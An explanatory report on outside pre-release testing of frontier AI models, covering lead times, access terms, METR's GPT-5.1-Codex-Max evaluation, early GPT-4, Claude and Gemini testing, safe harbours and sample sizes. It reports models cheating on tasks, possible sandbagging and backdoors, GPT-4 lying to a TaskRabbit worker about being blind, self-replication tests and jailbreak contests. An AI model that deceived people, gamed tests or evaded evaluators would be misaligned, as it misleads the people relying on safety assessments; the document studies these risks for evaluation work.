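# Outside testing of frontier AI models before launch: lead time, access terms and limits on automated testing

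## What outside testers do between first access and launch

AI companies often let other organisations test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day) before releasing it. These outside testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. The lead time is the calendar time between the testers' first access and the model's launch, and the company largely controls it.

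Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), do much of this testing. Both once had "AI Safety Institute" in their names. Small specialist organisations do much of the rest. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of virology.

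OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company uses outside testers partly to guard against blind spots and "self-confirmation", and that it hopes to gain public trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds that outsiders can check a developer's own tests or supply expertise the company lacks. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that governments want to know about new risks early enough to prepare for them.

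In most places no law requires outside testing before launch. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often undertake outside assessments voluntarily. The European Union's code of practice, which asks for at least 20 business days in most cases, applies to companies that sign it. UK AISI is not a regulator, as the British trade association techUK (2024) pointed out, and it does not certify systems as safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, in which the developer has a lot of say over when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester may publish.

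### One evaluation, stage by stage

In November 2025, METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and published an unusually detailed record that includes a dated log and the results.

The work starts before the tester has access to the model. Both sides sign a contract, normally with a non-disclosure agreement. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, everything an unreleased model outputs is confidential, and the tester needs written approval before publishing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the time before access to write and review its tests and draft the report of results, so that the tests can run as soon as the model arrives. It leaves the final prompts and settings until later because it can only tune them once it has the model.

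The company then opens an account for the testers. Testers mostly reach a model through an API, a channel that lets a program send text and receive replies, and one model may have several such channels with different permissions. METR got its first channel on 4 November. On 5 November it got another, which also showed the model's reasoning, and sent OpenAI a list of questions about the model.

Next the tester connects its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, such as a command line, and lets it work through a task in many steps. Mundane technical problems can arise at this stage. METR's access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lacked a setting for requesting several replies at once, so its scaffold used more tokens (the word fragments models read and write) on every action. METR raised the allowance to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest it had ever given.

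Testers then debug their setup. METR's (2024) guidelines for this kind of testing list several possible faults: a scaffold that cuts off part of the task description, a scoring script that marks right answers wrong, and an agent that waits in a queue for the model until whatever it was doing has expired. Each fault affects the score as if the model couldn't do the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to automated testing, puts debugging last, after the runs. Debugging makes sense at either point, since some bugs appear only after hundreds of runs.

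Once the test setup works, the team can start on elicitation, which means prompting, equipping and adjusting the model until a test shows its real ability. Under METR's guidelines, the team runs the model on a practice set of tasks and sorts the failures. Some are spurious, such as a refusal, or an answer that the model submits unchecked with most of its budget left, and the team must fix all of these. Others are real, such as poor reasoning about a hard technical idea, with no obvious fix. Others fall in between, because a fix that helps on one kind of task may do harm on another. The team then runs the practice set again, finds new failures and repeats the process. It may stop when it has addressed every major type of failure, or the top five if new ones keep appearing. METR described these rules as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

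After the elicitation work, the team does the runs that count toward its results. It uses a second set of tasks that it kept out of elicitation, because a scaffold tuned to the test tasks would make the model look more capable than it is. The team runs tasks more than once, because the same model with the same prompt can pass on one try and fail on the next.

Testers still need to check the raw score by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends software tools for this, which CAISI has used to find and fix cases of cheating in its own tests. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about UK AISI's practice, adds that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether the model could have passed more tasks with more engineering.

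Reading the test runs changed METR's main figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. An automated monitor checked 385 runs and flagged 27 as possible cheating, and METR's staff confirmed 14 of them. Marking those 14 as failures cut the horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. Dropping seven tasks that looked faulty would have raised it back to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR judged that neither change affected its view of the risk, but a difference of an hour could matter for a model close to a danger threshold.

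When a failure is spurious, METR's guidelines let the team repair the fault and run the task again, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a pass. Counting it as a pass is the quickest option and a cautious one.

In the write-up, the team explains why the model failed where it did and says it knows of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, which is hard to vouch for after a week. Finally, the team sends the text to the developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check for confidential material and leave its safety conclusions alone, and METR changed none of those conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

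### Lead time, testing window and working time

METR gives the length of this evaluation as two weeks, but the log shows that it did not include two weeks of testing. On 7 November OpenAI supplied another checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and on 11 November it told METR to treat that checkpoint as final. The next day it told METR that a bug might have affected the checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Apart from passages about an early checkpoint, everything in the published report comes from after that notice. METR sent OpenAI a draft on 14 November.

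The testing window is the part of the lead time in which a tester can run tests. METR's window for the results that counted opened two days before the draft went out. METR does not date individual runs, and it may have kept testing while OpenAI read the draft. Even then, it had at most about six days of testing in what it counts as a two-week lead time.

Staff working time also differs from calendar time. Over the same ten business days, five people put in fifty person-days and ten people put in a hundred. Published durations tend not to distinguish the two. METR (2024) designed an example protocol that a small team could complete in around a month, on a budget of a few million dollars. METR's accompanying guide says this assumes an experienced team that is already set up, and warns that catching and correcting failures may take a lot of labour.

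The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is more careful about what its figures include. Its lightest tier of testing is fully automated and takes a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. The standard tier adds manual elicitation and some red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave or reveal a dangerous ability), and takes one to two weeks of testing. The most thorough tier can take several weeks. UK AISI presented these tiers as an ideal it was working towards, so they indicate what testers think they need and are weaker evidence of what testers actually get.

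### An illustrative time budget

Suppose a team of five has signed its contract and written its tasks before access opens. The figures below are hypothetical and are given in business days.

| Stage | 20 days | 10 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and first test calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connecting the scaffold | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Debugging | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Elicitation on practice tasks | 6 | 2 | 0 |
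| Full runs | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading transcripts | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Repeating failed runs | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing up | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Developer's review | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 20 days, the team does everything and spends the most time on elicitation, perhaps three rounds. With 10 days, it does one round and doesn't repeat failed runs, so it has to leave those tasks out of the report or give a wide range for them. With 5 days, the team skips elicitation, reuses the prompts and scaffold that suited the previous model, makes a single pass and reads a sample of the transcripts. Finding that the model can do something dangerous is still useful, but the team can't say much about why it fails at a task.

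As the lead time gets shorter, the time left for studying the model shrinks faster. Setting up accounts and the scaffold, debugging, writing and review take 7 days of a 20-day lead time, 5 days of a 10-day one and 3.5 days of a 5-day one. That leaves 13, 5 and 1.5 days for studying the model, so a quarter of the lead time gives only about a ninth of the study time. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but any stage with a minimum length adds to this effect.

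Charnock and colleagues argue similarly that, in real evaluations, testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They rely on basic prompting, existing tools and public benchmarks, and usually lack the time to design or adapt a test, build a custom scaffold or re-run what failed. With 20 business days or more, they can do these things and sample the model enough times to get statistically reliable results. Longer access takes more of the developer's staff time for oversight and may delay the launch. It also leaves more time for the model to change, so the version tested may differ too much from the one released.

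Their argument rests on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave one team a week and another a month with the same model. They also assume constant staffing, so a longer window always brings more expert hours. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit comes from the extra days and how much from the extra hours of work.

METR did more in its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than that account suggests is possible in such a short time. It tried two other scaffolds, looked for faulty tasks and re-scored the runs in which the model cheated. It presumably helped that METR had already assessed GPT-5 and reviewed its failures in the same way. Even so, METR could not compare the scaffolds like for like, because for infrastructure reasons it could not run them all on the same tasks. Preparation can therefore save some time when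 the new model resembles the last one. For a model that needs new tests, Charnock and colleagues' account is probably more accurate.

### Why a bigger team does not solve it

Some of the work runs in parallel. One group can test the model on hacking while another tests it on biology, and reviewers can start reading the first transcripts before the last runs finish. METR sent its questions to OpenAI on the second day and had the most critical answers on 10 November, with testing under way in between.

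The core steps have to be done in order, though. If a team starts elicitation on a buggy scaffold, its results mostly reflect the bugs. The runs that count need fixed prompts and tools, or else the scores for different tasks come from different set-ups. The team also has to read the runs before it knows which ones to repeat. Extra staff can't make the model answer faster, and a rate limit, the developer's cap on how much a tester may send in a given time, slows every run regardless of team size. In the illustration, ten people with 10 days would put in as many person-days as five people with 20, but they would still lose a day to accounts and a day to the developer's review.

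If the checkpoint changes late, testers have to repeat most of this sequence. They can keep the scaffold and what they have learned about their own tasks. METR, for example, identified its faulty tasks by reviewing an earlier checkpoint's failures. But testers need new scores, because the old ones describe a model that nobody will release. In principle, they also need to redo the elicitation, since a prompt that suited one version may not suit the next.

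In the 20-day column, the full runs end on day 13. If a new checkpoint arrives that evening, the team has seven days left but needs ten for the runs, reading, repeats, writing and review. It can skip the repeats and hurry the rest, or report on the old version and label it as such. It has no time to redo the elicitation. The AI Security Institute has considered avoiding this problem by doing most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that resembles the final one, but it acknowledged that how to define "sufficiently similar" was an open scientific question.

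### What the tester may see, and what the developer tells it

Even with months of access, a tester could miss a problem because the developer has closed off the part of the system where it would show. Most outside testers get black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see or change the model's internals. They learn how the model responds to the prompts they thought to try, but no team can try more than a small fraction of the possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger.

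Testers can learn much more from black-box access if the developer also provides a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. When the ordinary version declines to explain how to culture a virus, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. The helpful-only version removes most of that doubt. Access to the chain of thought also helps. This is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, which developers often hide or summarise. It may show why a run failed, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately held back (sandbagging). OpenAI thinks some sandbagging might be visible only there. The text is useful only if training has not taught the model to disguise its reasoning, and METR sought OpenAI's assurance that training had not done this.

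Deeper access is possible in principle. With grey-box access, testers can see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each possible next token, or train the model further on their own data. White-box access covers everything, including the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it works. As of January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, no outside tester had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

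Developers also tell testers what went into the training data, how the product will run, what the company's own tests found and which safeguards it has built. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR accepted these statements without independently verifying them. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists a fuller package that included the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold and updated answers to a questionnaire.

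Time, access and information can partly make up for one another. Token probabilities, for example, let a team reach a firm result from fewer samples, and the developer's own test results help the team interpret its findings sooner. But Charnock and colleagues conclude that none of the three can replace the others. Even a team with the full training dataset would find it very hard to detect a backdoor from outside, and a team with five days will not get through a large set of documents.

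Testers usually need extra time to use extra access. METR could see the model's reasoning from its second day, but examined it in only 81 transcripts and hoped to cover all its main runs in future evaluations. One likely reason is a shortage of time. Another may be that the channel that showed the reasoning came without zero data retention, a promise not to store what the tester sends. An organisation that keeps its test tasks secret has good reason not to send them through such a channel.

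## GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, 2022 to 2024: early access on narrow terms

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it launched the model on 14 March 2023. That is a very long lead time compared with later launches. But most of the testers probed unfinished versions of the model by hand, and the one group that attempted something closer to a formal evaluation did not get the version that OpenAI released.

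### GPT-4's hand-picked experts

OpenAI described the exercise in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card, a document published with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The company approached researchers and professionals in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. It thanks 41 of them by name and notes that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans for the model. OpenAI admits that its selection favoured highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and probably also favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

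The experts mostly red-teamed by hand. Weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building exploits for them. One red teamer connected the model to a literature search, a molecule lookup, a synthesis planner and a tool that checked whether a compound was on sale, then had it look for purchasable substitutes for a given chemical.

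These people saw early versions, including one that OpenAI calls GPT-4-early, and later ones with half-finished safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to decide what to work on, added safeguards and tested again. This is a sensible use of early access because the company can still change the model, but it is less useful for judging the finished product. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) draws this distinction in describing Google DeepMind's practice. Some tests guide the developers while they improve a model, and "assurance" tests, which use prompts the developers have not seen, inform the decision to release it.

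The outside experts who worked on GPT-4 mostly helped improve the model. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release. The company also did the large-scale measurement in-house, using software that classified answers from successive checkpoints as acceptable or unacceptable.

### What the Alignment Research Center could and could not test

Unlike the other outside testers, the evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which later became METR, brought its own tasks and scaffold. OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let it fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples).

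ARC examined whether GPT-4 could keep itself running without human help. It built a program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. It then tested whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language-model API, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

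In one of the TaskRabbit tests, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker sent the solution. The model could therefore deceive a person to get a task done, but we can't infer how often it would from a single illustrative exchange.

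ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves and gathering resources. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so, but that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

Both gaps mattered. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same team, reports 48 runs in which four agents each tried 12 tasks. The agents could do only the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a file system. With almost the same scaffold, the launched GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than GPT-4-early. The results table doesn't name the agents, but the runs described in the text show that the launched GPT-4 finished four tasks, so GPT-4-early finished at most two.

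Some of that difference may be luck, since each task was run only once. The early version also had a shorter context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. But ARC did test a weaker model than the one the public got. OpenAI reported that the final version handled longer texts and solved problems better, and that weaknesses in these areas had limited the earlier versions.

OpenAI had turned GPT-4-early into the launch version partly by fine-tuning it to be more helpful and less harmful, not to make it better at replicating itself. If this still improved its results on ARC's tasks, someone trying to improve them could presumably have gone further. ARC, which was not allowed to fine-tune the model, had no way to check. Another six months with GPT-4-early would not have helped, because prompting an early version does not show what the final one can do, or what it could do after more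 training.

The team also had to watch the runs and handle refusals by hand. When a model declined a step, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would make a plan, then let it continue. This usually worked. In one phishing run on the launched GPT-4, the overseer did this ten times, about 6% of the agent's actions.

### Why METR does not call it an audit

METR later said that it should not be thought of as having audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would affect the decision to release. METR also said its access was insufficient for a proper evaluation, quoting OpenAI's list of what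 ARC had lacked.

More time would not have fixed any of this. If ARC had discovered in January 2023 that GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and pay for them, it could have told OpenAI, which might well have delayed the launch. But the arrangement did not oblige OpenAI to act, and ARC would have had no right to warn anyone else. METR dates its public report on GPT-4 and Claude to 17 March 2023, three days after GPT-4 came out.

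### Did testers really have six months?

Press reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing time used GPT-4 as a comparison. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which draws on a Financial Times report, says GPT-4 was tested for six months. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* says "up to six months" and cites an unnamed source who said the tests uncovered dangerous capabilities two months in.

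Six months fits the dates OpenAI gives for the start of recruitment and the model's launch, but the company doesn't say how long the experts or ARC had access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a table of published access times that an AI model compiled and the blogger miclchen spot-checked, also lists GPT-4's access duration as "not stated". Six months was most likely the length of the whole exercise, or the most that any one tester had. Someone who joined in January could have had only a few weeks.

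If the remark about two months is accurate, it is the best evidence that GPT-4's long testing schedule was useful, because a tester with two weeks would have finished long before anyone discovered the capabilities. The evidence would be stronger if the source had specified what the capabilities were, who found them, and whether anyone had been looking for them from the start.

### Claude

Less is public about the early evaluation of Claude, Anthropic's model. Kinniment and colleagues report results for Claude v1.3, which did no better than the GPT-4 agents. In one task, the team asked it to make sure that its scaffold would restart after a failure. Claude guessed the scaffold's location wrongly and wrote a command that would have shut down both the scaffold and itself if the scaffold had been on the same machine. METR also tested Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. The table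 that miclchen compiled covers only models with a known or approximate access time, and its first Claude entry is from February 2025.

Anthropic said that it had to provide significant science and engineering support to work with METR. Someone who wrote online as a participant on METR's side explained that Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that served its models, while METR needed the model to stay up and handle many requests. Both organisations were also growing quickly and kept changing their contact people. The same person thought that sharing a model was easy once the set-up existed. This is one anonymous recollection, but it is a plausible account of how a tester can have formal access for weeks but a working model for less of that time.

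### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro

Google's terms for Gemini were more open in that they made automated testing possible. According to the company's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), a small set of independent groups tested a December 2023 checkpoint of Gemini 1.0 Ultra "over a number of weeks". They covered autonomous replication, hacking, weapons and social harms, designed their own methods and wrote their own reports. They could use a chat window or send prompts in batches through an API.

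The groups had only black-box access, though, without the weights, the training data or a version of the model from before safety training. Google's safety filters, which screen content separately from the model's trained refusals, were on by default. Groups using the API could turn some of them down or off, but Google wanted most of the testing done with filters on so that the results would reflect what ordinary users experience.

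That is reasonable for checking whether the product is safe for ordinary users, but it is a poor way to learn what the model can do, because a blocked answer, like a refusal, leaves it unclear whether the model could have answered. Google's own teams tested the model for harmful content without the filters. They also gave it a command line and hacking challenges, and tried it on self-replication tasks, for which they cite Kinniment and colleagues. Google summarised the results of this in-house work, but its section on the outside groups describes their access terms and gives no findings.

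For Gemini 1.5 Pro, outside groups again had black-box access for "a number of weeks", this time to a February 2024 checkpoint. They could turn the safety filters off, and Google paid them. They still got only the safety-trained model and could not fine-tune it.

Google also disclosed that some groups tested full-time and others one to three days a week, so the same "number of weeks" can mean a fivefold difference in effort. The phrase is also hard to interpret because some groups probed the model by hand while others wrote automatic tests. Google kept much the same arrangement afterwards. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that outside groups had black-box access to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, again for "a number of weeks", and did not test the final candidate.

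### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages, worked on the model from early March to late June. About ten weeks of that came before the launch. Much of the work concerned the model's voice mode, which OpenAI first offered only as a limited trial, and this helps explain why testing continued after the launch.

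The testers worked on successive snapshots in four phases:

| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early checkpoints, one exchange at a time | Internal tool |
| 2 | 30 | Checkpoints with early safeguards, some longer conversations | Internal tool |
| 3 | 65 | Later checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards | Internal tool |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in live spoken conversation | iPhone app |

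This was a clear advance on GPT-4 in one way, since outsiders had access to the final candidates. Red teamers got the model to repeat falsehoods and conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional voice would make these more persuasive.

A voice app is built for one person having one conversation, so it is unsuitable for running hundreds of tasks with fixed prompts and counting the failures. OpenAI did that quantitative testing itself, building the tests from what the red teamers had found and scoring them by software or by hand. For its own study of biological risk, it also trained a research version of GPT-4o that would not refuse dangerous questions. Red teaming of the API, which would suit automated tests better, was still going on when OpenAI published the model's system card on 8 August.

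The long period of red teaming doesn't seem to have ensured enough time for the more formal tests either. Windows Central recounts a 2024 report, based on an unnamed source, that OpenAI's own safety team had little time to test GPT-4o and that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the team had run its tests. If the report is right, some people tested GPT-4o for ten weeks, but the tests meant to inform the launch decision were rushed at the end. METR published its evaluation on 7 August, twelve weeks after the launch.

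### The May 2024 survey

In May 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who had just started a blog on AI companies' safety practices, searched the public record for outside evaluations of their models. He found that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but had apparently received no special access since, though many people in AI safety assumed it had a standing arrangement to test new models before release. The only recent case he could find of a developer giving an evaluation organisation early access was Google DeepMind's sharing with UK AISI, which he called minimal. He wrote "Currently nothing" for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

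He had only public information, and private arrangements may have existed. His first version also left out the testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which he added after a reader pointed out the omission.

The companies could reply that they did plenty of outside red teaming, as they had promised the White House. Stein-Perlman answered that this was a different activity. In red teaming, as he described it, several people who know a field such as biology each spend around ten hours trying to get something dangerous out of the model, using whatever methods occur to them. In an outside evaluation, a team that specialises in elicitation runs a standardised, partly automated set of tests that it has spent something like 10,000 hours developing.

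The hours are rough guesses, but the distinction fits the cases above well. An expert with ten hours can follow up a strange answer, which no fixed test will do, but can't produce a score that someone can compare with the previous model's or say with much confidence that an ability is absent. Most of GPT-4's outside testers and GPT-4o's red teamers did this kind of work, and giving them more months would mainly have produced more conversations. ARC's work on GPT-4 fell somewhere in between, since ARC used its own tasks and scaffold but had a person oversee the runs. One reader of the survey objected that red teaming could beat the specialists if a company ran it as an open competition, but conceded that this would also train many people to misuse models.

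Stein-Perlman also argued that evaluators need deeper access than users will get. If a skilled team can fine-tune a model that has no filters or refusals and still can't get anything dangerous out of it, ordinary users with less access will very probably fail too. It is much less reassuring if a team finds nothing dangerous using only the public product, because millions of users will soon have the same access and far more time.

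Under his rule, a developer should either switch off each safeguard for the testers or say openly that its case for safety depends on that safeguard holding. The rule seems right, and it would have made Google's preference for leaving the filters on harder to defend. To keep them on, Google would have had to claim that determined users would not get round them, and the testers could then have tested that claim directly.

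Developers also had doubts about outside testing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Another reader of the survey relayed an unnamed company employee's view that outside evaluators were very slow and that the company was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. The company may well have been better at this, since its staff could fine-tune the model and use versions that did not refuse. Outside evaluators who had to edit refusals out of a run one at a time were bound to be slower.

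## Restrictions on automated testing and what they cost

Outside testers typed most of their prompts to GPT-4 and GPT-4o by hand. In automated testing, a program sends the prompts, usually through an API, so a small team can send thousands a day. A developer can restrict this by banning it in a contract, offering testers only a chat page, or giving them an API with a low usage cap. Some developers are publicly known to have used chat pages and caps. No developer appears to have published a pre-release contract that bans automated testing, but most such contracts are secret.

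### What the published rules forbid

The clearest public pre-release terms are OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* of 20 December 2024, which covered API access to forthcoming models including o3-mini. Researchers could use the access only for safety research and could not share it. They could not distil the models (train another model to imitate them), try to extract OpenAI's technology, or train any model on the outputs. OpenAI could read their prompts and the replies, and could withdraw features without notice. None of these terms forbade automated testing, but OpenAI's ordinary business terms also applied.

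A ban on automated testing would have made little sense, because OpenAI's invitation to apply, *Early access for safety testing*, encouraged researchers to build new evaluations. Its examples included AgentHarm, a benchmark of how harmful AI agents are, and a comparison of agents with human experts at AI research. Researchers could not run such tests at scale by typing into a chat page. Sherwood News, which interviewed four members of OpenAI's red teams, reports that the company's red teaming used both manual testing and automated systems, though OpenAI's own staff may have run the automated part.

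All of this concerns one company. Other developers could ban automated testing in secret contracts, so the lack of a published example is only weak evidence that they don't.

Some red-teaming contests explicitly ban automated testing. Gray Swan, a security start-up, runs an online arena where people compete to jailbreak AI models, or get past their safeguards. In 2025 it held a five-day contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference, with a rule headed "Manual Only" that prohibited scripts, bots and automated tooling. Participants could make unlimited manual attempts on a single anonymised model. In its Proving Ground, a practice area, Gray Swan lets people use AI tools to write their attacks but requires them to send every message themselves.

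These are a contest organiser's rules, and Gray Swan concealed which models and developers they applied to. At DEF CON, it said it required manual attacks because it wanted to reward human cunning. *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers Pressure Test Claude*, an article about the company, describes participants attacking models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so some unreleased models have probably been tested on similar terms. But the published rules don't tie the manual-only condition to any named unreleased model. OpenAI's o1-preview had been public for several weeks when Gray Swan added the o1 models to its arena in October 2024. A developer that uses the arena may also give other testers API access, so the rule doesn't necessarily prevent automated testing elsewhere.

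*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) found in August 2024 that Midjourney, which makes an image generator, prohibited automated interactions in its public community guidelines. The company offered no API for its then-current model, Midjourney v6, so anyone who tested it at scale would have broken the rules.

Other developers' public terms mostly restricted what testers could ask for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that in early 2024 the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others prohibited jailbreaking and similar attacks, though much safety testing consists of such attacks. Automation makes these breaches easier to spot. In October 2023 Inflection said that it monitored its chatbot, Pi, for misuse, including patterns of behaviour that suggested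 a systematic effort. A test suite running from one account would probably produce such a pattern.

Public terms matter because most outside evaluators work under no other terms. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most had only the same access as ordinary users.

### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during work in the public interest. They withheld most details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard when the company has also blocked the credit card and email address.

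They proposed that developers make two promises to researchers acting in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue them. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and would not claim that they had broken copyright law by bypassing technical protections. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, would reinstate any it wrongly suspended, and would run a transparent appeals process. In return, researchers would stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

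The value of a safe harbour depends heavily on who decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours for traditional security research, but kept that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues wanted universities, non-profits or a public body to vet researchers instead. Each organisation would get its own API key and be responsible for any misuse by its people.

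One objection is that attackers would pose as researchers. The proposal addresses this by making protection depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards. That works well for lawsuits, which come after the event anyway, but less well for decisions about closing accounts, because a company that leaves an account open while somebody extracts instructions for a weapon can't take the instructions back. Vetting in advance seems necessary for the most dangerous subjects.

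The legal risk may have been smaller than the risk of losing an account. Harrington and Vermeulen cite *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that people with legitimate access to information don't break the anti-hacking law by using that access for an improper purpose. Someone who jailbreaks a model through an ordinary account may therefore have breached only the terms of service. But the law was still unclear enough to worry researchers, and OpenAI had recently alleged that The New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking.

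Before the proposal came out, OpenAI read an early draft and widened its safe harbour to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. Five months later, Harrington and Vermeulen found that only two of the six developers they examined, OpenAI and Anthropic, explicitly protected security research. They could not establish that any of the six clearly protected safety research. Cohere's rules allowed adversarial attacks on its API if the tester reported harmful outputs immediately. Anthropic offered researchers $1,000 in API credits but no exemption from its usage policy. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending targeted safe harbours, so they had evidently not become standard practice.

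The proposal covers only models that are already public, and it includes no promise of higher rate limits. It would mainly help researchers who test a model after launch, when they have more time and can catch what a hurried pre-launch test missed.

### Thirty conversations or three thousand

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model gives in to a certain kind of harmful request. If the true rate is p and the tester runs n independent trials, the standard error (the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one) is

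√(p(1 − p)/n).

Because n is under a square root, a tester needs a hundred times as many trials to make the error ten times smaller.

If the model never gives in, the measured rate is zero and the formula gives an error of zero, which is too optimistic. Statisticians then use the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 3/n after n clean trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

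| | 30 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error when the true rate is 20% | 7.3 points | 0.73 points |
| Typical 95% range around a measured 20% | 6% to 34% | 18.6% to 21.4% |
| 95% upper bound after no failures | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure at least once | 3% | 95% |

A model that shows no failures in 30 test conversations could still fail in 100,000 of every million. Testing 3,000 conversations without a failure lowers that possible rate to 1,000 in a million, which could still be a lot for a product with millions of users.

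Small samples also make it hard to compare versions of a model. If the old version gives in 20% of the time and the new one 35%, the standard error on the difference is about 11 points with 30 conversations per version. A tester could easily mistake a real deterioration of 15 points for chance. With 3,000 conversations per version, the standard error is about 1 point.

At ten minutes each, 30 conversations take one person five hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. A large red team could share the work, but people tire and vary their wording, and they couldn't repeat the exercise exactly on a new checkpoint a few weeks later.

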